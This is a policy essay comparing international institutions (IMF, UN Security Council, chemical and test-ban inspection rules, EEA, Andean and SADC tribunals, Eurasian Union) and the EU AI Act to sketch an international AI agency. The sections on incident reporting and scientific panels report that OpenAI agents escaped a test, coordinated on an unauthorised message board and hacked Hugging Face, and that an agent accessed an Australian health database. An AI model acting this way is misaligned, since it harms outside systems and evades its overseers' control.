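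In December 2010 the IMF's members agreed to give more votes to China and other growing economies. The US Congress did not approve the change until December 2015, and it took effect the following month. China's share of the votes rose from just under 4% to about 6%. The 85% rule makes it easy for the Fund to keep lending while its members argue about power, but it also means they cannot reform the Fund without American consent.

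China has put up with this for decades, probably because the IMF demands little of a country that does not borrow from it, but an AI agency would make demands of China from the start. The 85% threshold would not help China much either if votes were allocated by computing capacity, because its 10% to 12% share would still be too small to block a decision.

#### The Security Council veto

A decision of the UN Security Council needs nine of 15 votes, and none of the five permanent members may vote against it. A permanent member can abstain without blocking the decision, whereas under qualified majority voting in the EU Council an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Russia or China can therefore let through a measure it dislikes without endorsing it, which has made it easier to impose sanctions on countries such as North Korea.

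The veto keeps rivals inside the organisation because none of them can be outvoted there. But the five permanent members can use it to protect their allies as well as themselves, and even to end work already under way. A panel of experts had monitored the sanctions on North Korea since 2009, and the Security Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year. In March 2024, 13 members voted for renewal and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it, and the panel closed at the end of April. If an AI agency's inspectors also worked under a mandate that expired every year, any member with a veto could end their work by blocking renewal. If the mandate were permanent, that member would need the others' agreement to end it.

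#### Inspections that proceed unless the council objects

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection" at short notice. The inspection goes ahead unless the OPCW's executive council of 41 member states votes within 12 hours to stop it. Blocking it requires three quarters of all the council's members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

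The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 reverses the default, so an inspection goes ahead only if the treaty's executive council approves it. If one state suspects another of a nuclear test and asks for an inspection on its territory, the council must decide within 96 hours, and at least 30 of its 51 members must vote in favour. China had wanted a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes, but settled for 30 after talks with the United States.

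Abstentions help an inspection go ahead under the OPCW's rule but help block one under the test ban treaty. If 12 members of the OPCW's council supported an inspection, 14 opposed it and the others abstained, it would go ahead. Under the test ban treaty, an inspection would not go ahead even if 29 members voted for it and nobody voted against it. Many governments would rather abstain than offend a great power, so the test ban treaty's rule could protect the accused.

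The chemical rule makes an inspection easy to start and almost impossible for the accused state's allies to stop. The nuclear rule makes frivolous requests unlikely to succeed, but inspecting a powerful state would require many governments willing to vote for it openly.

Neither council has ever held such a vote. No state has requested a challenge inspection since the chemical convention took effect in 1997, despite many public accusations. A government that requests one risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing and retaliation if they find something. The test ban treaty is still not in force because several countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it, including the United States and China, which have both signed it.

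In the five-member AI council, the chemical rule would require four votes to stop an inspection. If the accuser and the accused could not vote, only three members would be left, too few to stop one. The nuclear treaty's proportion would instead require three votes to approve an inspection. The EU, the United States and Japan could then send inspectors to a Chinese laboratory, while China would need two partners to send them to an American one. Given its position in 1996, China would probably ask for four votes to approve. A member that wanted to keep inspectors out would then need only one ally to block an inspection.

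## Copies of the EU model in other regions

Governments in Africa, Latin America and the former Soviet Union have tried to copy parts of the EU. In *Introduction to Symposium on Transplanting International Courts*, Alter and Helfer (2018) count eleven regional courts modelled on the Court of Justice. These copies are the best available evidence on whether directly applicable law, a court with compulsory jurisdiction, a common budget and qualified-majority voting can work outside the EU, and whether governments can adopt one without the others.

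### The European Economic Area

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which are in the EU's single market but not in the EU, adopt EU law through the European Economic Area (EEA) Agreement, in force since 1994. According to EFTA's *The Basic Features of the EEA Agreement*, before a new EU law applies there, experts from the three countries check whether it concerns the single market and needs adapting. Their ambassadors and the European Commission then add it to the agreement in a Joint Committee, which decides by consensus. Sometimes a national parliament must also approve it. As a substitute for the primacy of EU law, each of the three states has promised to pass its own statutes, where necessary, to make EEA rules prevail over conflicting national ones.

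The three countries may send experts to the Commission's committees while it drafts a law, but they have no vote on it. They can refuse to adopt the law, but the EU can then suspend the related part of the agreement, and their companies would lose access to that part of the market. Norway came closest to a refusal in 2011, when its government said it would reject a directive opening postal services to competition. A new government dropped the objection in 2013. Delay is far more common than refusal. On 1 October 2025, 615 EU acts were waiting to be incorporated into the agreement, according to the EEA Joint Committee (2025).

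Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which belong to the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), did not want the Commission to police them, so they set up their own EFTA Surveillance Authority. It can take a state to the EFTA Court, which has three judges, one nominated by each country. It can also fine companies, and in 2020 it fined the Norwegian telecoms company Telenor €112 million for abusing its dominant position. The EFTA Court upheld the fine two years later. Under the *Surveillance and Court Agreement*, both bodies must take account of the EU court's rulings. But the EFTA Court gives national judges only advisory opinions, and it cannot order a state to pay a daily penalty like Hungary's.

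The two sides first planned a joint court. The Court of Justice rejected that plan in December 1991 because outside judges would have interpreted rules identical to the EU's and could have influenced how the EU interpreted its own. The Court might raise the same objection if the EU joined an AI agency whose tribunal ruled on duties copied from the AI Act.

#### The AI Act in the EEA

The AI Act became law in the EU in August 2024, but more than two years later it still did not apply in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, the three EEA countries outside the EU. A Norwegian ministry note of 12 November 2026, reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), says that the Act is not yet part of the EEA Agreement and that Norway has set no final date for its own AI law. The government had planned for that law to take effect in late summer 2026. It now hopes to put a bill to parliament in spring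 2027, but the timing depends on talks with the EU, according to Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026). Teige's *Europe’s AI Delay Reaches Norway* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government opened a consultation on the changes in the Digital Omnibus. In the meantime, Norwegian companies that sell AI systems in the EU have to follow the Act there. The Future of Life Institute notes that all three countries attend the AI Board as observers.

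The Commission's power over general-purpose models is one of the points the two sides have to settle. An earlier ministry note, in Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*, concludes that the EEA version of the Act will need special wording on this power. Norway's welfare agency, Nav, told the government that it could not see how the Act's penalties would affect Norwegian developers of general-purpose models. There is a precedent in financial regulation, where the Surveillance Authority has issued binding decisions to banks and other financial firms in the three countries since 2016, based on drafts from the EU's financial supervisors. The AI Office could likewise draft an order to a Norwegian developer for the Surveillance Authority to sign.

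The ministry says that Norway has few or no developers of general-purpose models, so the delay affects almost no company. Even so, Norway's government, which is friendly to the EU and has said since 2024 that it wants the Act, has not managed to take over the Commission's powers in two years. An AI agency would start from a much worse position if it asked the United States to let a foreign body give orders to its largest technology companies.

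The EEA shows that states can accept law from outside, and a court to enforce it, without a vote and without joining the common budget. Its non-EU members do pay for the EU programmes they take part in, and they give grants to poorer EU members. They accept these terms to get access to a market many times larger than their own. A middle-sized country might attach itself to an AI agency on similar terms, in return for access to chips or to the best models. Neither the United States nor China depends on anyone else's AI market to that degree.

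### The Andean Tribunal of Justice

Five South American countries copied the European design more completely, though they had no large market to join. According to Alter and Helfer's *Transplanting International Courts*, the Andean Pact of 1969 followed the European Community's treaty design but left out a court. Ten years later its members decided to add one, the Andean Tribunal of Justice. The Tribunal has the EU court's main procedures and holds that Andean law has direct effect and primacy. Andean legislation is also directly applicable, and a majority of members can adopt most of it.

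The Tribunal became the third most active international court. It had issued more than 1,400 rulings by the time Helfer, Alter and Guerzovich studied its record in *Islands of Effective International Adjudication*. More than 90% of its cases concerned intellectual property, such as patents and trademarks. Alter and Helfer found that by the end of 2014 it had answered only 114 questions from national judges on all other subjects, including tariffs, taxes and farming.

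The Andean Tribunal's patent rulings changed what governments did, even when those governments were under pressure from abroad. In the 1990s the American company Pfizer discovered that a heart drug, later sold as Viagra, also treated impotence, and it applied to patent the new use. Andean law forbade second-use patents, so Peru's patent office refused. In June 1997 President Alberto Fujimori issued a decree allowing them, and Pfizer got its patent in January 1999. Peruvian makers of generic drugs complained to the Andean secretariat, which took Peru to the Tribunal and won in September 2001. The patent office revoked the patent within months. Its officials told Helfer and colleagues that once the Tribunal has interpreted the law, "our own interpretation is void". The government never repealed the decree, but it did not press the office to apply it.

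Helfer and colleagues give three reasons why this success did not spread to other subjects. First, Andean rules on trade and taxes are vaguer and full of loopholes, because the members trade mostly with countries outside the region and care less about integration. Second, the Tribunal reads the rules narrowly, which gives people less reason to sue. Third, and perhaps most important in their view, few people outside intellectual property have a professional interest in making governments obey. Patents and trademarks have specialised agencies, lawyers who appear before them every week, and companies that lose money when an agency ignores the law. In Europe, associations of lawyers and judges promoted Community law across many fields, but Alter and Helfer say comparable groups in the Andes were absent or poorly organised.

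The Andean record is mildly encouraging for an AI agency. It suggests that an international court can be effective in one technical field even where national courts are weak, provided each country has an office whose staff treat the court's rulings as final. Several governments already have AI security institutes that could grow into this role. The Andean Tribunal of Justice's *Cuaderno Judicial 02 2025* (2025) explains that the Tribunal also accepts questions from administrative bodies that exercise judicial functions. An AI tribunal could likewise let national regulators consult it without waiting for a lawsuit.

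The Tribunal could make small states resist a pharmaceutical company, but the members still controlled the rules, and they rewrote them when a much larger power offered something they valued more. In December 2005 the Tribunal struck down a Colombian decree that gave drug companies five years of exclusive rights over their test data, a protection the United States wanted in a trade agreement. The Andean governments changed the rule in April 2006. Venezuela, which opposed the trade deals that Colombia and Peru were making with Washington, announced its withdrawal from the Community the same month. In 2008 the other members outvoted Bolivia to loosen the patent rules again, so that Peru could carry out its agreement with the United States.

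### The tribunal that governments switched off

The Southern African Development Community (SADC), a regional bloc that then had 14 members, opened a tribunal in Windhoek in 2005. Individuals and companies could sue a government there once they had tried the national courts.

Mike Campbell, a white Zimbabwean farmer, used this right in 2007. Zimbabwe was taking land from white farmers without compensation and had changed its constitution so that they could not challenge the seizures in court. In November 2008 the tribunal held that Zimbabwe had denied Campbell and 77 other farmers access to justice and discriminated against them by race. It ordered the government to leave them on their land and to compensate three who had already lost theirs.

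President Robert Mugabe's government refused, arguing that too few members had ratified the tribunal's protocol for the tribunal to have any authority. In January 2010 Zimbabwe's High Court declined to enforce the judgment, because doing so would have undermined the country's land reform. The tribunal reported Zimbabwe to the SADC summit, where heads of state decide by consensus and Zimbabwe had a seat.

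The summit took no action against Zimbabwe. In August 2010 it ordered a review of the tribunal and did not reappoint judges whose terms were expiring. The reviewers concluded that the tribunal had been lawful all along. The leaders then stopped it from hearing any cases, and in 2014 they adopted a new protocol under which only states could sue. Too few states have ratified the protocol for the new tribunal to open.

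Some national courts tried to support the tribunal. In 2013 South Africa's Constitutional Court let farmers enforce the tribunal's order for legal costs against Zimbabwean government property in South Africa, and in 2018 it held that President Jacob Zuma had acted unlawfully by joining in the suspension. Neither ruling could reopen the tribunal, because its existence depended on the summit.

The United States later disabled the WTO's appeals court in a similar way, by blocking appointments, but it acted alone. In southern Africa, governments that had no land dispute of their own went along with Zimbabwe, presumably because they thought they might be sued next. An AI tribunal would therefore need protection both from a single obstructive member state and from its member states acting together. EU governments could also close their court, but only through a treaty amendment ratified by every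 member state.

### The Eurasian Economic Union

Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan founded the Eurasian Economic Union in 2015, and Armenia and Kyrgyzstan joined the same year. The union has a commission in Moscow and a court in Minsk. On paper, the commission can make decisions on matters such as tariffs and product standards that apply directly in all five countries, a power most international bodies lack.

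Russia has about four-fifths of the Eurasian Economic Union's population and an even larger share of its economy. The United States would hold a similar position in an AI council that weighted votes by computing capacity. An earlier customs union among the three founders weighted votes, giving Russia 57% and Belarus and Kazakhstan 21.5% each. Decisions needed two-thirds, so Russia could block any proposal and needed only one partner to pass one. In 2012 the founders replaced this system with a new commission in which every member has an equal vote. Russia probably agreed because its neighbours feared losing their independence, and because it kept a veto on anything important.

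Governments exercise that veto in bodies above the commission. The commission's board has two members from each country and decides most matters by a two-thirds vote. A member state that objects to a board decision has 15 days from its publication to ask a council of deputy prime ministers to cancel or amend it. If the state is still dissatisfied, its prime minister can take the matter to the other prime ministers and then to the presidents. The decision has no effect in the meantime. All three bodies decide by consensus, so a single government can hold up a decision for as long as it keeps objecting. But under the AI Act, a government that wants to suspend a European Commission order to a developer has to ask the EU's courts to do so.

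The court has similar gaps. Member states can sue each other or the commission, and companies can sue the commission but not a government. Under the 2014 treaty, the commission cannot sue a member state, and national judges cannot refer questions to the court. Both routes existed under the union's predecessor, so the members removed them deliberately. If a state ignores a judgment, the winner can complain to the presidents, but the losing state's president has a veto.

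Russia has sued under this system, and in 2017 the court partly upheld its complaint that Belarus had wrongly seized goods travelling from Kaliningrad, Russia's Baltic territory, to the rest of Russia. But when Russia restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods to Kazakhstan in January 2016, Kazakhstan did not sue, although its own trade suffered. Ukraine, which was outside the union, brought a case at the WTO, where a panel accepted Russia's national security defence in 2019.

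An AI agency built around the United States alone could easily end up like this, with directly applicable rules for routine matters, a court that mostly hears complaints about the secretariat, and a dominant member that the others hesitate to sue.

### Taking the features one at a time

| | Directly applicable law | Court with compulsory jurisdiction | Common budget | Qualified-majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
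| EEA (three non-EU states) | No, each act needs incorporation | Yes, without fines on states | Payments to EU programmes and grants | No vote in the EU, consensus in the Joint Committee |
| Andean Community | Yes | Yes | Members' dues | Simple majority on most subjects |
| SADC, before 2010 | No | Yes | Dues and foreign donors | No, consensus |
| Eurasian Economic Union | Yes, but governments can suspend decisions | Yes, but the commission cannot sue states | Dues, mostly Russian | Two-thirds on the commission's board, consensus above it |

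Governments copied the EU's budget less than any other feature of its model. The best-known attempt is in West Africa, where the regional bloc ECOWAS charges a 0.5% levy on goods that its members import from outside the region. The levy is meant to give ECOWAS its own income, but national customs officers collect it, and several governments have passed the money on late or only in part. ECOWAS has no equivalent of the EU's power to charge interest automatically and recover the arrears in court.

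Directly applicable law has been copied more successfully. Seventeen mostly French-speaking African countries belong to OHADA, an organisation that writes common business law. Its uniform acts on companies, insolvency and similar subjects override national law as soon as they take effect, and a common court in Abidjan hears the final appeals. Adopting an act takes the support of every government that votes, so no state can be outvoted. Most members had also inherited similar French commercial codes, so they gave up little by sharing one. OHADA is strong evidence that law of this kind can exist outside Europe, but it governs how companies incorporate and go bankrupt, which no government considers a threat to its survival.

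### Why the features hold together in the EU

If states can adopt the features separately, something must explain why the EU has all four and why they have lasted there. Two scholars offer different explanations.

Joseph Weiler, a legal scholar, set out the first in *The Transformation of Europe* (1991). He borrowed the terms "exit" and "voice" from the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that unhappy members of any organisation can either leave or speak up. Weiler added that a state can exit either by leaving altogether or by staying and quietly ignoring the rules it dislikes, which he called selective exit. Most treaties leave room for a good deal of this. The Court of Justice closed off selective exit in the 1960s and 1970s, when national judges began to apply European law against their own governments. Governments that could no longer ignore a rule had to care much more about how the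 Community made it, so they insisted on a say in each decision. The informal veto that followed the Luxembourg compromise gave them one.

On this account, the veto helped strengthen European law. Governments tolerated a powerful court because no law could pass over their objections. Majority voting became normal only in the late 1980s, when European law was already part of everyday legal practice. Drafters of an AI treaty who introduced binding law and majority voting at the same time would be attempting something the EU's founders did not achieve.

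In *The Choice for Europe* (1998), the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik argues that European governments integrated mainly for economic gain and bargained hard over the terms. Each had reason to doubt that the others, or their successors in office, would keep the bargain. A new minister might, for example, close a market again under pressure from a domestic industry. To make their promises credible, governments delegated power to the Commission and the Court and pooled it through majority voting. They did so only where the expected gains were large and the temptation to cheat was real.

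Moravcsik explains the EEA better than Weiler does. Norwegian governments have accepted thousands of rules with little voice in making them, because access to the market is worth more to them than a vote. If Weiler were right, Norway should have demanded more of a say. Norway keeps a right to refuse each law, which fits Weiler's view, but it has hardly used it. The southern African case also fits Moravcsik. The tribunal enforced property and human rights against member governments. Those governments had gained nothing from one another by promising to respect these rights, so none of them lost a valuable bargain when the tribunal closed.

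The Andean record fits Weiler's theory better. Governments ignored many Andean trade rules and felt little need to fight over them. In intellectual property, where the patent offices applied the Tribunal's rulings, governments turned to voice and rewrote the rules, and Venezuela left altogether. Neither theory predicts that patents would be the exception, since governments had no special enthusiasm for patents. Helfer and colleagues' explanation, based on agencies and specialised lawyers, accounts for the exception better.

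Both accounts fit the Eurasian union. Its members made law that applies directly but kept the power to block it, as Weiler would expect. The smaller members would gain most from a court that could bind Russia, but Russia had no reason to give them such a court because it has little need to make its promises credible to countries that depend on it.

If Weiler is right, the United States and China might at first accept strong rules from an AI agency only if they can veto new ones. If Moravcsik is right, a veto will not be enough, and they will accept such rules only if each gains a great deal from the other's restraint and cannot trust a promise alone. A shared fear of losing control of advanced AI could motivate them to accept, but mutual distrust alone would not, because it also makes each side unwilling to be bound.

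The evidence for either view is limited. Scholars have only about a dozen copies to compare, and the governments that made them differ from the EU's in wealth, trade and the strength of their own courts, so scholars cannot easily isolate the effect of any single feature. Nearly all the copies deal with trade and business inside one region, and none includes two rival great powers.

The EU's beginnings are a closer match on that last point. France and West Germany had been enemies until 1945, and in 1952 they placed their coal and steel, the raw materials of war, under the High Authority. But West Germany was still under Allied occupation, and American troops protected both countries, so they were not rivals in the way the United States and China are now. The same six governments also signed a treaty for a common European army in May 1952, but the French National Assembly rejected it in August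 1954 by 319 votes to 264.

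## Parts of the EU system that an ordinary treaty can reproduce

Much of the AI Act consists of thresholds, forms, deadlines and expert opinions, which states could write into an ordinary treaty or, in some cases, agree on without one. Companies would still need a reason to follow the rules. In the EU, they comply mostly because they want to sell there.

### The compute threshold

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. Engineers usually estimate the number of operations by multiplying the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. Its developer has two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue that the model is an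 exception. Unless the Commission accepts this argument, the developer must assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert. The criteria include parameter count, dataset size and number of registered users, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). This power matters because developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing.

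An agency could put the same number in an annex to its treaty, and each member could copy it into national law. California wrote a threshold of 10²⁶ operations into a state law in 2025, and South Korea also uses 10²⁶.

Keeping the threshold current would be harder. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the EU threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal Commission note that put a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026 but set aside work on the criteria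 for systemic risk. In April 2026 the Commission had not yet committed to a change. An agency that needed every member's consent would probably keep its first threshold for years. The treaty should instead follow the EU's procedure and let the secretariat set a new threshold that takes effect unless the political council rejects it.

A treaty would weaken designation more than it would weaken the threshold, because an agency's designation would apply to the developer only through its government, which might think the agency was wrong about the model.

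### One form for every model

The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes a Model Documentation Form. Developers use it to record a model's design, size, training data, computing power and energy use. The form marks which answers are for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build products on the model.

An agency could adopt this form almost unchanged, and developers that had already filled it in for the EU would have little extra work. But the form may not need an agency. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that overlapping networks of regulators, standards bodies and experts can adapt to AI faster than one central body. They point to the internet, whose technical standards come from a loose group of organisations with little government involvement. Microsoft's *Global Governance*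 (2024) also divides the work between industry standards, national regulation and international bodies, though Microsoft has an obvious interest in how much power such bodies get.

An ordinary treaty can probably reproduce the EU system's paperwork. Since 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has published reports from AI developers on how they follow a code of conduct that the G7 governments drew up. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the first round. But unlike the European Commission, the OECD cannot punish a company for a misleading report. To get honest answers, an international agency would need its member countries to make false declarations an offence in their own law.

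### Reports of serious incidents

Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and explain how they responded. The code of practice adds deadlines for a first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

The incidents of summer 2026 showed how uncertain the duty to report incidents is. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act after its agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required this. Herbosch (2026), a member of the EU's scientific panel, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it did, but that the next incident might fall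 outside the rule. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, citing a Commission spokesperson, reports that OpenAI then filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", although it was in contact with the AI Office about it. The article notes that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

Treaty drafters could avoid some of this by listing events instead of degrees of harm. Any escape from a test environment or unauthorised access to an outside system would count, even if nobody yet knew what damage it had done.

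Nuclear safety offers a good precedent. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing for two days, until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. A convention on early notification was in force by 27 October that year. It requires a state to warn others, directly or through the IAEA, of an accident that could affect them. It does not provide for fines, and both the United States and China belong to it.

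Victims of an AI incident may be even slower to notice it than the Swedes were. On 23 September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The AI Act does not oblige a developer to tell Australia about such an event, but an international register could pass on a report of it. The Center also describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, so they already accept some cooperation on them.

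A treaty's weakness is that governments, rather than companies, would normally do the reporting, and a government might prefer to protect a national champion. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other developers' models. An international agency could open all three without new national laws, but only national law could protect employees from being dismissed for using them.

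### The code of practice

Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models. The chapter on safety and security is for the few whose models carry systemic risk.

The code is detailed enough to cover a company's internal management. One commitment requires a developer to decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides independent assurance, and then to give those people enough staff, money and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment using practice from other safety-critical industries and turns it into a checklist. An international agency could use such material unchanged.

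About 26 companies signed the code at the start, but Meta refused, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and no Chinese developer was on the list.

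The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that signing the code adds no legal duties, because the code is only guidance on duties that the Act already imposes. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, which the European Commission says gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty. They also join a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code. Meta, which did not sign, has to comply with the same law but must prove it some other way, and the Commission has warned non-signatories to expect more questions.

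An agency's code would have no such law behind it. The closest test of such a code is a set of safety commitments that 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish plans for managing severe risks and to hold back a model if they could not keep those risks acceptable. No regulator could enforce these promises, and the signatories included Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, companies that later rejected all or part of the EU's code or never signed it. An agency could probably get a similar turnout for its code, but some companies would withdraw if the agency's members then made it enforceable.

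### Powers that escalate in stages

Like the Commission, an agency could start with questions and move to tests and demands only if the answers are poor. The early steps need little legal force when a company wants to look responsible. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, volunteered documents after the summer's incidents.

When those documents fell short, the law let the AI Office require more. An agency in the same position could ask again, say publicly that it had received no proper answer, or report the company to the agency's political council. These steps would put pressure on a developer that cares about its reputation or whose government supports the agency. With any other developer, the agency would have no further steps to take when the case became serious.

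### Two scientific panels

The EU and the UN both appointed panels of AI scientists in 2026, but the UN's panel has no regulator to advise. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The European Commission set most of the EU panel's rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025).

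| | EU scientific panel | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 60 | 40 |
| Appointment | By the Commission, after an open call | By the General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Nationality | At least four-fifths from the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein | At most two members from any country |
| Term | Two years, renewable | Three years |
| Confidential information | Limited access through the AI Office | No right of access |
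| Power to trigger action | Qualified alert | None |
| Output in 2026 | Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, no known alert | A preliminary report and a brief on AI agents |

The EU panel has limited access to company secrets. A member working on a particular task can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, but only with the support of a third of the panel, or 20 people. The AI Office can refuse. If it agrees, only that member and up to two colleagues see the reply, for a limited time.

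The UN panel reviews existing research, and its mandate excludes military AI. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) says that the panel's preliminary report, presented in Geneva in July, contained evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the panel's September brief on AI agents described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board before they hacked Hugging Face.

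The UN panel, which has no powers and could only analyse what others had found out, published an account of the incident about two months after it happened. The EU panel was still deciding the scope of its first work on loss of control and other risks at its meeting on 23 November, according to the European Commission. But its members had helped to write questions that OpenAI and Anthropic had to answer.

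#### An alert that nobody has to act on

Even in the EU, the panel's scientists have a right to little more than a quick decision on their alerts. The AI Office must decide within two weeks whether to use its powers or close a qualified alert, though it can pause the deadline by asking for more information. The European Commission's regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information, but not when it closes an alert.

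Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from its panel of scientific advisers during the year before August 2026, while it still lacked full powers to investigate. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so there was nobody to raise an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

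The World Health Organization offers better evidence. On 30 January 2020 it declared the new coronavirus an international emergency, its highest alert at the time, and gave governments non-binding advice. Many did little until March, and an independent review later called February 2020 a lost month. Still, the declaration gave countries that acted early a reason and some political cover, and the others could not claim afterwards that they had not been warned.

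An AI alert would probably work in the same uneven way. It would be useful if some members could act on it under their own laws, for example by questioning the developer or suspending the model in government offices. If it went privately to a secretariat that had no power to act on it, it would be no more useful than the scientists writing to a newspaper. The alert would be more useful if the agency had to publish it, without the dangerous details, and the developer's government had to reply publicly by a fixed date. These duties are mild enough for an ordinary treaty.

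### Why foreign developers comply in the EU

Virkkunen said in October that the AI Office had sent its first requests to developers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Developers outside Europe have a reason to answer, because the EU can shut them out of a market of 450 million people.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the wider pattern in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, both called *The Brussels Effect*. Bradford argues that companies often apply EU rules worldwide, though nobody outside Europe requires them to. For this to happen, five conditions must hold. The market must be too large to abandon, and the regulator must be able to enforce its rules and want stricter ones than other countries have. The rules must apply to something that cannot move away, such as consumers, rather than something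 that can, such as capital. Finally, companies must find it cheaper or easier to keep one standard everywhere than to keep a separate one for Europe.

Apple's responses to two EU laws show how much depends on the last condition. One law required phones to have a common charging port by the end of 2024, and Apple switched its new iPhones to that port worldwide in 2023, because making two kinds of phone would have been wasteful. When the other law made Apple allow rival app stores in 2024, Apple did so only in the EU, because software is easy to divide by country.

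AI falls between these cases. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted that parts of the EU's rules would spread, both because companies would choose to follow them outside the EU and because other governments would copy them. A developer trains a large model once, at great expense, so tests and security measures during training benefit users everywhere. The leading American signatories of the code each have one safety framework for the whole company. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also resembles the EU's in places.

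There is also plenty of evidence against this effect. Meta has barred companies based in the EU from using some of its models that handle images, which shows that a developer can exclude Europe. Canada's AI bill died in January 2025, and Japan passed an AI law that year with no penalties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The effect seems real for safety practices that a company sets up once, but weak for anything it can vary by region.

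Regulators also cannot use market access to control a model that its developer never sells. If a company used its most capable system only for its own research, the AI Act might not apply to that system.

#### American pressure

The US government has tried to deter the EU from enforcing these rules. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned European governments against regulating AI too heavily. Ten days later President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs over foreign digital taxes and regulation, and in August he also threatened to restrict exports of American chips.

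The pressure grew in December 2025, after the Commission fined Musk's social network X €120 million under a different law, the Digital Services Act. The US trade office named European companies that might face restrictions in return, including Mistral AI. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that act, from entering the United States. The Center on International Cooperation reports that in September 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

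It is hard to say how much American pressure has achieved. European companies also wanted the delay for high-risk systems, so the pressure may not explain it. The Commission kept the August 2026 date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, and within weeks it was questioning American developers. But it has not yet fined one under the AI Act, and a fine would probably bring the threats back.

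### How members could lend an agency their markets

An international AI agency would not control access to any market, but its members could agree to let a company sell advanced models in their countries only while it answers the agency's questions and admits its testers. Each member would pass one law to that effect, and the agency would keep a list of the companies that comply. Some designs apply the same idea to whole countries by certifying their national rules.

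The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, already relies on others' power in this way. It has a small secretariat in Paris and no founding treaty, and its members include the United States and China. When it puts a country on its "grey list", banks elsewhere check that country's transactions more closely, which makes trade and borrowing more expensive. Pakistan was on the list from 2018 to 2022 and rewrote many of its laws to get off it.

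The Montreal Protocol went further and used trade restrictions to get countries to join. From 1990, its members banned imports of the main ozone-destroying chemicals from non-members. Staying out became expensive, and every state eventually joined.

Even without the United States, a coalition could have a market that developers would want to keep. The EU, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, Canada, Brazil, South Korea and Australia together produced about $42 trillion of goods and services in 2025, against roughly $31 trillion for the United States. Few American developers could justify to their investors giving up all eight markets. A coalition of small countries would have much less effect, because a developer might leave their markets.

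The US government would pressure the members one at a time, and Australia or South Korea would find that harder to resist than the EU does. The treaty should therefore close the members' markets to a developer automatically once the agency reports that the developer has refused an inspection, so that no single government has to decide to punish an American company. The rule would also have to cover the members' own developers, or it would look like protectionism and probably break the members' trade commitments.

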